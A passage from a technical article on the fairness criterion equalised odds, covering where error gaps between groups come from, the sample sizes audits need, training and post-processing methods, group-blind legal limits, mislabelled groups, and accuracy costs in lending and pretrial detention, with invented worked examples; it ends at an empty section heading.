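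Some of the remaining gap may not come from a lack of information about either sex. The model has a lower false positive rate for women (0.033, against 0.111 for men) but a higher true positive rate for men (0.612, against 0.552 for women). This resembles groups E and F, where one cut-off gave two groups different error rates. Chen and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone, and fewer women pass it because fewer women have high incomes. One of their methods put the unavoidable error at 10 to 19 per cent for men and 4 to 7 per cent for women. The lower figure for women does not mean that the features are more informative about them, because predicting "no" for every woman would be right 90 per cent of the time.

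Chen and colleagues looked for groups with an unusually large gap, to find out which new features might help. Among executives and managers, who made up 12 per cent of the sample, the model missed 41 per cent of the high-earning women and 16 per cent of the high-earning men. In other occupations it missed 54 per cent of the high-earning women and 46 per cent of the high-earning men. Chen and colleagues suggest that "manager" covers too many different jobs and that finer categories would help.

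The second task was to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The model used the 10,000 most frequent words in clinical notes from the first 48 hours of 25,879 adults' stays at a Boston hospital. Of the five ethnic groups compared, patients recorded as "Other" had the highest error and Hispanic patients had the lowest, although Hispanic patients were only 3 per cent of the total and white patients were 71 per cent. The size of a group therefore did not determine how well the model predicted it. Hispanic and Black patients had very different error rates, although about 10 to 11 per cent of each group died.

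More training data reduced the error in every group and narrowed some of the gaps, but not for every kind of patient. Among patients whose notes pointed to cancer, error ranged from 12 per cent for Hispanic patients to 30 per cent for those in the "Other" group. The learning curves for these patients had flattened, so more records seemed unlikely to help. This suggests a noise problem, although the flattening is the only evidence for it. Chen and colleagues recommend adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories for these patients.

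In the third experiment, they predicted the star ratings of 13,244 book reviews from the text and compared reviews of books by men with reviews of books by women, which made up 18 per cent. Because the outcome is a number, they measured average squared error instead of a pair of error rates. The error was 0.224 for male authors and 0.358 for female authors. When they kept the number of reviews of books by men at 1,939 and increased the number for women from a tenth of that to the same number, the error for female authors fell well below the error for male authors. Collecting more reviews of books by women could therefore remove the gap.

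This is the clearest case of variance of the three. The supporting extrapolation is less convincing, because it implies that with unlimited data the error would be about 0.001 for both sexes, which would mean predicting star ratings from text almost perfectly.

### Does adding data from a small group close the gap?

In the book experiment the extra reviews came from the same source as the original ones. A hospital or a bank that has run out of its own records has to look elsewhere. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested this with intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change in accuracy for each ethnic group at the first hospital. Averaged over the hospitals, the best, median and worst choices of added hospital changed accuracy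 by these amounts:

| Group | Best addition | Median addition | Worst addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | +4.2 points | +0.6 | −4.1 |
| White patients | +2.3 points | +0.7 | −3.4 |
| Other patients | +6.1 points | +1.2 | −3.4 |

Adding another hospital's data typically did almost nothing to a group's accuracy, and a bad addition lowered it about as much as a good one raised it. Doubling the training set should reduce variance, but patients elsewhere differ in ways that can lead the model to learn patterns that don't hold locally. Neither raising a group's share of the training data nor choosing hospitals whose patients from that group resembled the local ones reliably raised its accuracy. Accuracy improved most where the added data brought the model's share of "yes" predictions for a group closer to the group's base rate. This finding has limited use, because the gap between those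 two shares can never exceed the error rate, so the gap and the error rate tend to fall together.

Some of the scatter is probably due to chance. At one hospital, every addition of data raised accuracy for Black and white patients, and nearly every one lowered it for the "Other" group. That group made up 5 per cent of the hospital's patients, or about 21 people in a test sample of 400, so changing one prediction moves its accuracy by almost 5 points. Averaging over five rounds of testing reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In a second data set, adding emergency admissions to the training data of a model for urgent admissions lowered accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, but the urgent records included only 17 Black patients.

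A cheaper way to enlarge the sample is to add people whose outcomes nobody recorded. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) apply the decomposition of Chen and colleagues to this case in *Fairness Constraints in Semi-supervised Learning*, and point out that the model must guess the missing outcomes, which puts errors into the training labels.

A different experiment keeps the total amount of training data fixed and changes only the mixture of groups. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models for reading chest X-rays, classifying skin images and detecting toxic comments. For each way of dividing the data in two, such as men and women or two sources of images, they trained on 11 mixtures, from none of one group to only that group. The mixture mattered in some cases but not others. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not its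 final training had included any, but the skin model was almost 10 points less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them.

The usual explanations, that a group was rare in the original data or that the model handled it badly, did not consistently predict whether the group gained from a larger share of the data. The effect was predictable from how differently the model internally represented people from the two groups who had the same outcome. If it represents them alike, it learns about both groups from an example of either. For two large radiology models, this meant that balancing the data by sex or race did little, while balancing by the type of image raised average group accuracy by about 3 points. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that training a separate model for each group in their own data sets increased both groups' errors, because neither model could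 learn from the other group's data.

Those results concern accuracy within groups, but equalised odds could fail even where accuracy is equal across groups. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) studies group fairness directly and reports that over-sampling an under-represented group can leave a classifier more biased against that group. On this evidence, a bank that wants more records of borrowers like those in B should collect them from its own market if it can, and retrain on part of the new data before paying for the rest, since it can't tell from the group's size or current error what the extra records will do.

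### How many people does a check need?

Scarce data also makes it hard to tell whether a system meets equalised odds. Suppose an auditor has 100 people from a group who truly have the outcome, and the system finds 80 of them. The measured true positive rate is 0.8, but another 100 people would probably give a slightly different figure. The usual 95 per cent margin is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or about 8 points either way, so the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88.

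The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of people with the outcome. To bring it down to 2 points, the auditor needs about 1,540 such people. If the base rate is 0.1, that means 15,400 members of the group, and if the group is a fifth of all applicants, 77,000 applicants. In the census experiment, the test set held about 215 women who earned more than $50,000, and the margin on their false negative rate was 6.4 points, slightly more than the gap between women and men. The hospital data had even fewer cases. Of 832 Hispanic patients, about 86 died, which leaves roughly 21 deaths in a test set of a quarter of the patients, and the groups' false negative rates mostly could not be told apart.

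Smaller gaps take more people to detect. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, suggest using the required number as a measure of bias. They take published results for five face-recognition systems and apply a standard formula for comparing two proportions. One system had true positive rates of 65 per cent for Asian women and 80 per cent for Asian men, and 154 faces of each sex would be enough to detect the difference. Another had rates of 93.4 per cent for Black women and 93.8 per cent for Black men, and detecting that difference would take about 89,000 faces of each sex. By the same formula, the bank's gap, 0.7 against 0.9, takes only about 65 repayers in each group to detect, so its 100 repayers in B are enough to show that the bank fails equalised odds.

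Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017) observe in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* that no finite sample can establish that a system's error rates are exactly equal across groups. Even within the sample, matching the rates may be impossible. If one group has two people with the outcome and the other has three, the share of them the system finds can only be 0, 1/2 or 1 in the first group and 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 in the second, so the shares match only if the system finds everybody or nobody.

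Woodworth and colleagues therefore set a tolerance. Call the larger of the two gaps, in true and in false positive rates, the system's discrimination, and let α be the level the auditor will not accept. Their test flags a system if the gap in the sample exceeds α/2. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the test clears a system with no gap and flags one whose real gap is α or more, provided that the sample size n satisfies

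n > 16 × ln(32/δ) / (α² × P)

where P is the share of the population in the rarest combination of group and outcome. At the bank the rarest combinations are B's repayers and B's defaulters, each a tenth of the applicants. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of error, the formula gives about 103,000 applicants, where the bank has 1,000. Halving the tolerance multiplies the number by four. If the rarest combination were one applicant in a hundred, the auditor would need more than a million.

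These numbers are sufficient, but an auditor could manage with far fewer, because the proof covers every possible pair of rates and uses loose general inequalities. We can apply the formula that Ivrissimtzis and colleagues use to the same demands, checking both error rates with a 5 per cent chance of a mistake in either direction and assuming rates near one half, where a gap is hardest to see. The formula gives about 750 people in each combination, or 7,500 applicants, which is a fourteenth of the bound.

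The more durable result is that the data requirement grows with the inverse square of the tolerance and in inverse proportion to the frequency of the rarest combination of group and outcome. Woodworth and colleagues argue that the second dependence is unavoidable. Only B's repayers provide evidence about how a system treats B's repayers, so adding applicants from group A does not help, however many there are.

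Scarce data also makes it hard to learn a fair model. Woodworth and colleagues' two-step procedure needs about as many examples to guarantee a small gap as an auditor needs to detect one. Getting close to the best possible accuracy takes more examples, and their bound on that number grows as the model becomes more complex and as the smallest combination of group and outcome becomes rarer. Using a more flexible model to reduce bias can therefore increase variance, and such a model for group B may need more borrowers from B than the bank has.

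### Intersecting groups

Equal error rates for each sex and each ethnic group do not guarantee equal rates for, say, older women of one ethnicity, so a thorough auditor has to compare every combination. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands already make 40 combinations, each containing people with and without the outcome.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows how few people remain in each group when data are divided by several attributes. In one deliberately sparse setting, 4,522 people from the census data fall into 228 combinations of four attributes. The average combination has 20 people, of whom 5 have the outcome. In credit records of 15,000 people in Taiwan, divided among 285 combinations, the average combination has about 12 people with the outcome. The paper uses the term "resolution limit" for the point at which the uncertainty in a gap exceeds the gap itself.

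Comparing many small groups also makes it more likely that some will look badly predicted by chance. Suppose a system has a true positive rate of exactly 0.8 in all 228 groups, and that each group has five people with the outcome. Each group then has a 6 per cent chance that the system finds two or fewer of those people, for an apparent rate of 0.4 or less. About 13 of the 228 groups would look that bad by luck alone. Since equalised odds holds every group to the level of the worst-predicted one, a developer who treated these apparent rates as the true ones would lower the system's performance for the other groups because of sampling error.

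Many audits make this mistake by using a fixed threshold, such as treating any gap above 0.1 as a violation. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, compared this practice with tests that account for each group's size, working mainly with demographic parity. They trained and audited a model on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data, and for one small group the fixed threshold signalled unfairness in about half of them. Under their own test, the data did not establish a violation on any split. On the census data, the threshold made the opposite error, missing a large group's gap, which was small but too consistent to be chance.

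They also worked out how small a group can be before an audit becomes pointless. If a system refuses 90 per cent of everybody, a group needs at least 35 members for even a refusal of every member to count as evidence of unfairness, because 35 people would all be refused by chance with probability 0.9 to the power 35, or 2.5 per cent. For a true positive rate, only people who have the outcome count. If a system recognises just a tenth of those people in the population at large, and a tenth of the group has the outcome, the group needs about 350 members.

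Training a model to remove gaps that are only noise harms its predictions. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes penalising only the part of a gap that sampling error cannot explain. A gap of 0.30 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.12 to 0.48 counts as 0.12, and a gap whose interval includes zero counts as zero. The method was tested on a German credit data set with 500 people in training and 32 groups, where almost no gap in true positive rates was distinguishable from chance. With this filter, the model kept its original log loss, a measure of how far predicted probabilities are from the outcomes, of about 0.53. Without it, a strong fairness penalty raised the loss to about 0.69. A model that gives everybody a probability of one half also scores 0.69, so the penalty had removed nearly everything the model had learned.

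Across five data sets, the filtered method had the lowest log loss among methods that at least halved the statistically established gaps. On the sparse census data its log loss was 0.383, compared with 0.411 for the closest unfiltered method, but on the German data the two were almost equal. The comparison somewhat favours the filtered method because the measure of the gaps, like the filter, counts those that aren't statistically established as zero.

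The filter can miss large gaps in small groups. Suppose a group includes only five people with the outcome, and its true positive rate really is 0.4, compared with 0.8 everywhere else. A one-sided test at the 5 per cent level would flag the group only if the system found one of the five or none, which happens about a third of the time. In the other two-thirds, the method misses a gap of 40 percentage points, and no statistical refinement will reveal it until the auditor finds more members of the group whose outcomes are known.

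## How is equalised odds achieved, and when do the methods fall short of the limit?

So far the bank has met equalised odds by changing the outputs of a finished model. It can also build the requirement into training, so that the trained model already has similar error rates in every group. Neither method can beat the limit, which is the lowest of the groups' ROC curves for the best possible score, and both can end up well below it. This can happen when the bank corrects a model that has discarded useful information, is not allowed to use an applicant's group in its decisions, or has wrong records of who belongs to which group.

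Other methods alter the training data and then train a model in the usual way. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, report that models trained on such data still had substantial gaps between groups.

### Building the constraint into training

Agarwal and colleagues propose a method that works with any model whose training procedure accepts a weight for each example. They call it a reduction because it turns fair training into a series of ordinary weighted training problems. The open-source toolkits Fairlearn and AIF360 both include versions of it.

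The method compares each group's error rates with the overall rates. The bank's model approves 430 of the 500 repayers (0.86) and 70 of the 500 defaulters (0.14). Group A's true positive rate is 0.04 above the overall rate and group B's is 0.16 below it. Group A's false positive rate is 0.04 below the overall rate and group B's is 0.16 above it. The bank chooses a tolerance, and each of the four group rates must lie within that distance of the corresponding overall rate. Each group rate has an upper and a lower limit, which makes eight constraints. Two groups can be on opposite sides of the overall rate, so the gap between them can be up to twice the tolerance, as *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on such methods, points out. To keep gaps to at most 0.1, the bank would set the tolerance at 0.05.

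The algorithm attaches a price to each constraint and tries to minimise

error rate + sum over the constraints of price × (deviation − tolerance)

where the deviation is how far a group's rate lies above or below the overall rate, in the direction that the constraint limits. It then repeats four steps:

1. Set the prices. In the first round all eight are equal, and their total can never exceed a fixed cap.
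2. Convert the prices into a weight for each training example, and train an ordinary model on the weighted examples.
3. Measure the new model's deviations. Raise the price of each constraint that the model breaks and lower the price of those it meets with room to spare. Prices depend on the exponential of the accumulated violations, which is why the algorithm is called "exponentiated gradient".
4. Combine all the models trained so far into a mixture. Stop when neither a different model nor different prices would change the total cost by more than a small set amount.

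Suppose the only nonzero penalty is 0.25 times B's shortfall, the amount by which its true positive rate falls below the overall rate. Approving one more repayer in B removes one error in 1,000, which lowers the error rate by 0.001. It also raises B's true positive rate by 1/100 and the overall rate by 1/500, so B's shortfall shrinks by 0.008 and the penalty falls by 0.002. The total reduction is 0.003, so the algorithm gives B's repayers three times their normal weight. Approving one more repayer in A also lowers the error rate by 0.001, but it raises the overall rate and so widens B's shortfall, which adds 0.0005 to the penalty. A's repayers therefore get half their normal weight. If the multiplier were above 0.5 instead of 0.25, approving a repayer in A would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error rate, and the algorithm would label A's repayers as defaulters for that round.

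The result is a mixture of models. For each applicant, the bank picks one at random and follows its prediction. The mixture can reach error rates between those of the individual models, much as a coin toss between two thresholds does. The group labels affect only the weights, so the bank doesn't need to know an applicant's group when it decides, as it does with post-processing.

Agarwal and colleagues present the result as the most accurate mixture of models of the chosen kind that meets the constraints on the training data. This assumes that step 2 finds the best weighted model every time. In practice it finds a good model rather than the best one, so the final mixture also falls short of the best.

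*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (Boubekraoui, d'Aloisio and Di Marco, 2026) extends the algorithm to outcomes with more than two classes. Equalised odds then requires that, for every true class, each possible prediction be equally likely in every group. With three classes, nine probabilities have to match. In step 2, the algorithm gives each training example one weight per class and relabels the example with the class whose weight is highest. The extended algorithm can also enforce demographic parity and equalised odds together.

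They tested it on seven data sets with several classes and three with two, mostly using logistic regression. On the data sets with several classes, it left smaller gaps and predicted better than a post-processing method that generalises the one Hardt and colleagues proposed. The post-processed models did worse than plain logistic regression on a combined score of fairness and accuracy.

The equalised odds score used in this comparison is a weak measure because it adds the gaps in true positive and false positive rates with their signs, so opposite gaps cancel. The bank's model would get a perfect score of zero even though its true positive rate is 0.2 lower in group B and its false positive rate is 0.2 higher. A second measure, the largest gap between groups in the share of any class that the model classifies correctly, would show the bank's gap of 0.2. The post-processing method did worse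 on that measure too.

### Correcting the wrong model

Woodworth and colleagues show how badly post-processing can do when it starts from the wrong model. In their example, a bank has 1,000 loan applicants in two groups of 500, G and H, and knows each person's group and whether they have a savings record.

| Group | Savings record | Would repay | Would default | Share who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
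| G | yes | 360 | 10 | 97% |
| G | no | 90 | 40 | 69% |
| H | yes | 40 | 90 | 31% |
| H | no | 10 | 360 | 3% |

Group predicts repayment better than the savings record does, with an error of 10 per cent against 20 per cent. The most accurate yes-or-no rule is to ignore the savings record and lend to everybody in G and nobody in H, because the repayment rate is above one half in every row for G and below one half in every row for H.

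Suppose the bank now post-processes this rule. Everyone in a group has the same prediction, so any lottery gives the group's repayers and defaulters the same chance of a loan. Equalised odds also requires that chance to be the same in both groups. All 1,000 people therefore have the same chance, and half of the decisions are wrong.

Lending to people with a savings record would have met equalised odds without any correction, because it approves 80 per cent of the repayers and 20 per cent of the defaulters in each group. It gets 20 per cent of decisions wrong. Woodworth and colleagues state the result for any ε between 0 and 1/4, where predicting from group has error ε and predicting from the other feature has error 2ε. When ε is 0.01, those errors are 1 and 2 per cent, but the corrected model is still wrong half the time.

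A bank can avoid this problem by storing the percentages in the last column as scores. It can then approve the people with savings records by setting a threshold between 69 and 97 per cent in G and between 3 and 31 per cent in H. The yes-or-no rule had merged the two rows within each group, and no later correction could separate them. Hardt and colleagues' guarantee for post-processing applies to the best possible score, but a score close to it works nearly as well.

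Trained models often fall short of that score because developers limit how complex a model can be. Woodworth and colleagues give a second example in which the model may use only one feature. Training selects group, the more informative one, so the model's score depends only on group. Post-processing again gives a constant, with a squared error of 0.25, while the best fair one-feature model has an error of 0.16 when ε is 0.1. Few lenders would have a model this crude, and the loss should be smaller with many useful features. But whenever a model relies on group, or on stand-ins for it, at the expense of features that predict outcomes within groups, correcting it afterwards will lose some of the available accuracy.

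To remedy this, Woodworth and colleagues split the training data in half. The bank uses the first half to train the most accurate model it can find among those whose error rates differ between groups by less than a set tolerance. In the example, this rules out lending by group, whose error rates differ by 1, and leaves lending by savings record. The bank then uses the second half to post-process the model and remove most of the remaining gap.

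The second step, post-processing, is needed because a model that satisfies equalised odds on its training data can violate it on new people, and more flexible models are more prone to this. Post-processing adjusts only four numbers, so it has little capacity to overfit. It also adds little error at this stage. Woodworth and colleagues prove that removing a gap of α adds at most α to the error rate, so a model with 20 per cent error and a gap of 0.03 ends up with at most 23 per cent. The bank still needs to know each applicant's group for this step.

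### How hard is it to train the right model?

The first step of the remedy is to find the most accurate model that meets a fairness constraint, which can take impractically long. Woodworth and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and predict yes if the total is positive. In the worst case, learning a fair one takes time exponential in the size of the problem, even if its loss may exceed the best achievable by nearly 1/8 and a gap of nearly 1/8 may remain between groups. The proof assumes that no fast algorithm can tell random systems of parity equations from systems that have a near-solution, an assumption that many computer scientists use but nobody has proved.

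The proof starts from an ordinary learning problem known to be hard under this assumption. Woodworth and colleagues put that problem in one group and add a second group with only two kinds of people, whom a model can classify easily. A model with low overall loss must do well in the easy group, and equalised odds then requires it to do well in the hard group too. An algorithm that solved the fair problem quickly could therefore also solve the original problem quickly.

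This does not contradict Agarwal and colleagues, who assume a procedure that solves each weighted training problem. Solving those problems is the hard part. Ordinary training is also hard in the worst case but usually works well enough, so the theorem gives little reason to expect failure on a typical credit data set. It does rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to work on all data.

Woodworth and colleagues also offer a weaker criterion that makes training easy. "Equalised correlations" requires only that the score's covariance with group be what their separate relationships with the outcome imply:

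cov(score, group) × var(outcome) = cov(score, outcome) × cov(outcome, group)

For linear models this is a single linear constraint, and correcting the best unconstrained model afterwards loses nothing. When the features, group and outcome follow a joint normal distribution, the constraint is equivalent to equalised odds. Otherwise, a model can meet it and still be far from equalised odds. The bank's own model meets it despite gaps of 0.2, because the two groups have the same base rate and the model approves half of each, which makes both sides of the equation zero.

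### Where the law requires group-blind rules

Post-processing usually needs a group-aware rule, which treats the same score differently in different groups. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A lottery that reverses predictions in only one racial group would alter the results in this way.

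The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other traits, and its regulations generally stop them from asking about race at all. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, note that credit card companies may not ask about race but must still show that their decisions do not discriminate. Mortgage lenders are an exception because federal rules require them to request applicants' race and sex so that regulators can monitor lending. They can use this information to audit a model, while a card company usually has to guess it. In university admissions, Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, cite the Supreme Court's ban on the use of race.

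An executive order of April 2025 directed US federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal results. The order reduces the legal pressure on firms to close gaps between groups, but it does not lift the ban on group-specific cut-offs in hiring.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, religion, health and some other traits unless an exception applies. The prohibition does not cover sex or age. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets developers of high-risk systems use the restricted data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and requires them to delete it afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems. This kind of exception suits constraints during training, which need group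 labels for a limited time, better than group-specific thresholds, which need every applicant's group for as long as the system runs.

### What a group-blind rule costs

*Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) gives an example in which a group-blind rule is far worse than the limit. Two groups are the same size and have a base rate of one half. The decision maker gets a yes-or-no signal about each person's outcome, which is always right in the first group and wrong with probability 2ε in the second. Suppose ε = 0.1 and each group has 500 people.

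| Rule | Wrong in first group | Wrong in second group | Error overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the signal, no constraint | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Equalised odds, group-aware | 100 | 100 | 20% |
| Equalised odds, group-blind | 250 | 250 | 50% |

A group-blind rule has only two settings, the chance p of a "yes" after a positive signal and the chance q after a negative one. In the first group the false positive rate is q, because people without the outcome always have a negative signal. In the second group it is 0.8q + 0.2p, because a fifth of people without the outcome have a positive signal. The two rates are equal only if p = q, which means everyone has the same chance of a "yes" whatever their signal. The same is true for any ε above zero.

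A group-aware rule has an error of 20 per cent. The second group has a false positive rate of 0.2 and a true positive rate of 0.8, and post-processing cannot reduce its error below 20 per cent. The decision maker therefore leaves this group's predictions unchanged and reverses a random fifth of the first group's, which gives both groups the same rates. In general, the error is ε without the equalised odds constraint, 2ε for a group-aware rule and one half for a group-blind one.

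The bank is in the same position if it has only its model's predictions. When it could use group membership, it made 700 correct decisions out of 1,000 under equalised odds. Without group membership, it can do no better than approve everybody with the same probability, which gives 500 correct decisions.

Part of this collapse comes from demanding exact equality. If van Rooyen's decision maker accepts gaps of up to 0.05, the group-blind error falls to 40 per cent and the group-aware error to 17.5 per cent. At a tolerance of 0.2 the constraint no longer binds, and both errors are 10 per cent. The other part comes from the signal, which carries no information about a person's group. A bank with a full set of features can often infer group from them, and a group-blind model that it trains under fairness constraints will use that information. The model may then treat people differently according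 to features that reveal their group, even though group is not one of its inputs.

Hou and Zhang quantify how much worse a group-blind rule does than a group-aware one when the features give partial information about group. Their bounds are for equal opportunity and do not carry over directly to equalised odds. The best group-aware rule sets a separate threshold for each group. The best group-blind rule shifts the threshold for each applicant according to how strongly the features point to one group or the other.

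The size of this shift depends on a multiplier. The multiplier never exceeds 1 for group-aware rules, however small the permitted gap, but for group-blind rules it can grow in inverse proportion to the gap, and it magnifies errors in estimating the rule from data. One term in the worst-case loss is the multiplier divided by the square root of the sample size. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 people this term is about 0.1 for a permitted gap of 0.1, and about 0.5 for a gap of 0.02, which is as bad as guessing. Errors in predicting group also add to the loss of group-blind rules.

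In Hou and Zhang's simulation with five features, the lowest possible error at a permitted gap of 0.20 was 21.7 per cent for group-blind rules and 15.5 per cent for group-aware ones. At a permitted gap of 0.08 the figures were 26.3 and 16.1 per cent, so the tighter requirement raised the group-blind rule's error much more. On census data, where the task was to predict high incomes and the groups were men and women, both kinds of rule had an error of 15.1 per cent at a permitted gap of 0.04. The census features include marital status and other details that help to reveal sex, which may be part of the reason the group-blind rule did as well. Tightening the requirement also hardly raised the error of either rule, so there was little loss for blindness to add to. How much accuracy a bank would lose by using a group-blind rule therefore depends on its data, and the simulation and census figures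 probably mark a fairly wide range.

### Wrong or missing group labels

A bank that is allowed to use group membership still needs to record it correctly. Suppose a random tenth of the applicants in each group are recorded in the wrong group. Recorded group A then contains 720 people from A and 20 from B, and recorded group B contains 180 from B and 80 from A. The bank measures true positive rates of 0.895 and 0.762, a gap of 0.13, when the real gap is 0.2.

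If the bank post-processes the model with these figures, it will reverse about 17 per cent of A's predictions instead of 25 per cent. Suppose it learns applicants' true groups by the time it decides, as an employer might at interview. A's real true positive rate then falls to 0.765 while B's stays at 0.7, a gap of 0.065. The bank makes about 752 correct decisions out of 1,000, compared with 700 under exact equality. Its decisions are more accurate but less equal because the wrong group labels made the model look fairer than it was, so the bank corrected it less.

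*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* proves that correction of this kind cannot widen either gap if two conditions hold. First, among people with the same true group and outcome, errors in the group labels must be unrelated to the model's predictions. Second, for each outcome, the two groups' shares of wrong labels must add up to no more than 1. The bank meets both conditions, and its shares add up to 0.2.

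The first condition can easily fail when a firm guesses the labels. For example, if it infers race from postcode and the credit model also uses postcode, the errors in the two will tend to be correlated. The paper gives counterexamples in which even a moderate violation of the first condition, or a tiny violation of the second, makes the corrected model less equal than the original. It advises against post-processing when either condition is in doubt.

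The problem is worse if the group labels are also wrong when the bank decides. Mozannar and colleagues show that a rule can then satisfy equalised odds for the recorded groups but violate it for the real ones. At the bank, reversing 17 per cent of predictions in the recorded group A makes the rates equal for the recorded groups, but the true positive rates for the real groups are 0.779 in A and 0.693 in B.

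A rule that doesn't use the labels avoids this particular problem. If the labels are wrong at random, Mozannar and colleagues prove, such a rule satisfies equalised odds exactly for the recorded groups if and only if it does so for the real ones. Unequal rules still look more equal than they are, as the bank's gap of 0.13 shows. But an auditor who knows how often labels are wrong can undo the distortion. Among the bank's repayers, the recorded group A contains 360 people from A and 10 from B, and the recorded group B contains 40 from A and 90 from B. If a and b are the real true positive rates, then

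(360a + 10b) / 370 = 0.895

(40a + 90b) / 130 = 0.762

and solving the two equations gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.7, up to rounding.

Mozannar and colleagues have each person report their true group with a known probability and a false one otherwise, so the lender never knows anybody's group for certain but can still recover the totals. An auditor then needs more data to reach a given precision. With two groups, their bound on the amount needed is about 60 per cent higher than with accurate answers if 90 per cent of answers are true, and 81 times as high if only 60 per cent are.

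To train a model from such answers, they adapt Woodworth and colleagues' two steps. The first trains a group-blind model with the exponentiated-gradient algorithm, using the reported groups. The second post-processes that model using the reported group, choosing the four probabilities so that the error rates match across the real groups. It estimates those error rates by solving equations like those above. This correction requires knowing the rate of false answers. A lender that infers group from surnames or postcodes has to estimate how often it is wrong, which it can do only if it knows the group of some applicants.

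## How much accuracy does equalised odds cost in practice?

In the invented example of the bank, equalised odds cuts correct decisions from 860 in 1,000 to 700. Studies of real data report losses ranging from a fifth of a lender's profit to less than one percentage point of accuracy. Some of this range comes from the data, but more comes from what the researchers counted as a loss and how much inequality they allowed to remain.

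### Credit scores from 2003

Hardt and colleagues estimated what equalised odds would cost a lender in the 2016 paper that named the criterion. They used 301,536 credit scores from 2003, for people recorded as Asian, black, Hispanic or white. Their hypothetical lender makes money on borrowers whose default rate is below 18 per cent. They calculated the most it could earn under each of several rules, as a share of what it would earn with the most profitable threshold for each racial group.

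| Rule | Share of maximum profit | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everybody | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% | 7.2% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% | 19.8% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% | 30.2% |

In the credit-score case study in "Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning", equalised odds cost the lender 2.75 times as much profit as equal opportunity and about two-thirds as much as demographic parity. A single threshold for all groups cost almost nothing, but black applicants who would not have defaulted were still much less likely to qualify than white or Asian ones.

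The extra loss under equalised odds comes from restricting how the lender treats people who would default, which equal opportunity does not do. The scores predicted default best for white applicants, so under equal opportunity the lender can turn away more white defaulters. Under equalised odds it has to approve defaulters at the same rate in every group, including the group for which the scores work worst.

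The bank example illustrates how large the difference can be. Suppose the bank earns $18 on each loan a borrower repays and loses $82 on each default, so it breaks even when 18 per cent of borrowers default. As before, it has only the model's yes-or-no predictions.

| Rule | Repayers and defaulters approved in A | Repayers and defaulters approved in B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 360 and 40 | 0 and 0 | $3,200 |
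| Equal opportunity | 280 and 31 | 70 and 30 | about $1,290 |
| Equalised odds, lending at (0.3, 0.7) | 280 and 120 | 70 and 30 | −$6,000 |
| Equalised odds, lending to nobody | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | $0 |

Under equal opportunity, the bank loses $1,200 in group B but can cover this with its profit from group A, where it still refuses most defaulters. Equalised odds would make it lend to 120 defaulters in A instead of 31. The bank would do better to lend to nobody, even though that means giving up all its profit.

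Under equalised odds, the lender in the credit study kept four-fifths of its profit, but it also became more cautious. Hardt and colleagues report that applicants in all four groups who would have repaid found it slightly harder to get a loan.

The 19.8 per cent loss does not predict what a real lender would lose. The study counted a default on any account that a person held. At the usual cut-off for prime-rate loans, 18 per cent of people defaulted on at least one account, but the chance of default on an individual new loan was only about 2 per cent. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure because it showed the difference between the two criteria more clearly. They also used the 2003 scores unchanged, and a lender with better predictions for the worst-predicted group would lose less.

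### Releasing defendants before trial

In many American courts, judges use risk scores to help decide whether defendants should await trial at home or in jail. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, treated this as a problem of maximising public safety while satisfying a fairness constraint. They showed that, for several definitions of fairness, the best rule sets a different risk threshold for detention for each race. Using data from Broward County, Florida, the source of the COMPAS records, they concluded that the trade-off between safety and fairness "can be large in practice". That conclusion covers several definitions of fairness, so it is not an estimate for equalised odds alone.

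An invented example shows where the loss comes from. A court can detain 150 of 400 defendants, who come from two groups of 200. In group J, 100 defendants have a 40 per cent chance of rearrest and 100 have a 10 per cent chance. In group K, 50 have the higher chance and 150 the lower. If safety is the only aim, the court detains all 150 defendants with a 40 per cent chance of rearrest.

A false positive here is a detained defendant who would not have been rearrested. Under the safety-only rule, the false positive rate is 40 per cent in J (60 of 150) and 18 per cent in K (30 of 165). To equalise the rates without changing the number of people it detains, the court has to release about 23 high-risk defendants in J and detain about 23 low-risk ones in K.

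| | Detain the 150 riskiest | Equalise false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate in J | 40% | 31% |
| False positive rate in K | 18% | 31% |
| Rearrests among those released | 25 | 32 |
| Correct predictions, of 400 | 285 (71%) | 271 (68%) |

The second rule also comes close to equalised odds, because it detains 62 per cent of J's future reoffenders and 64 per cent of K's. Accuracy falls by only about 3.5 points, but rearrests among released defendants rise by 28 per cent.

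### Is the cost in criminal justice overstated?

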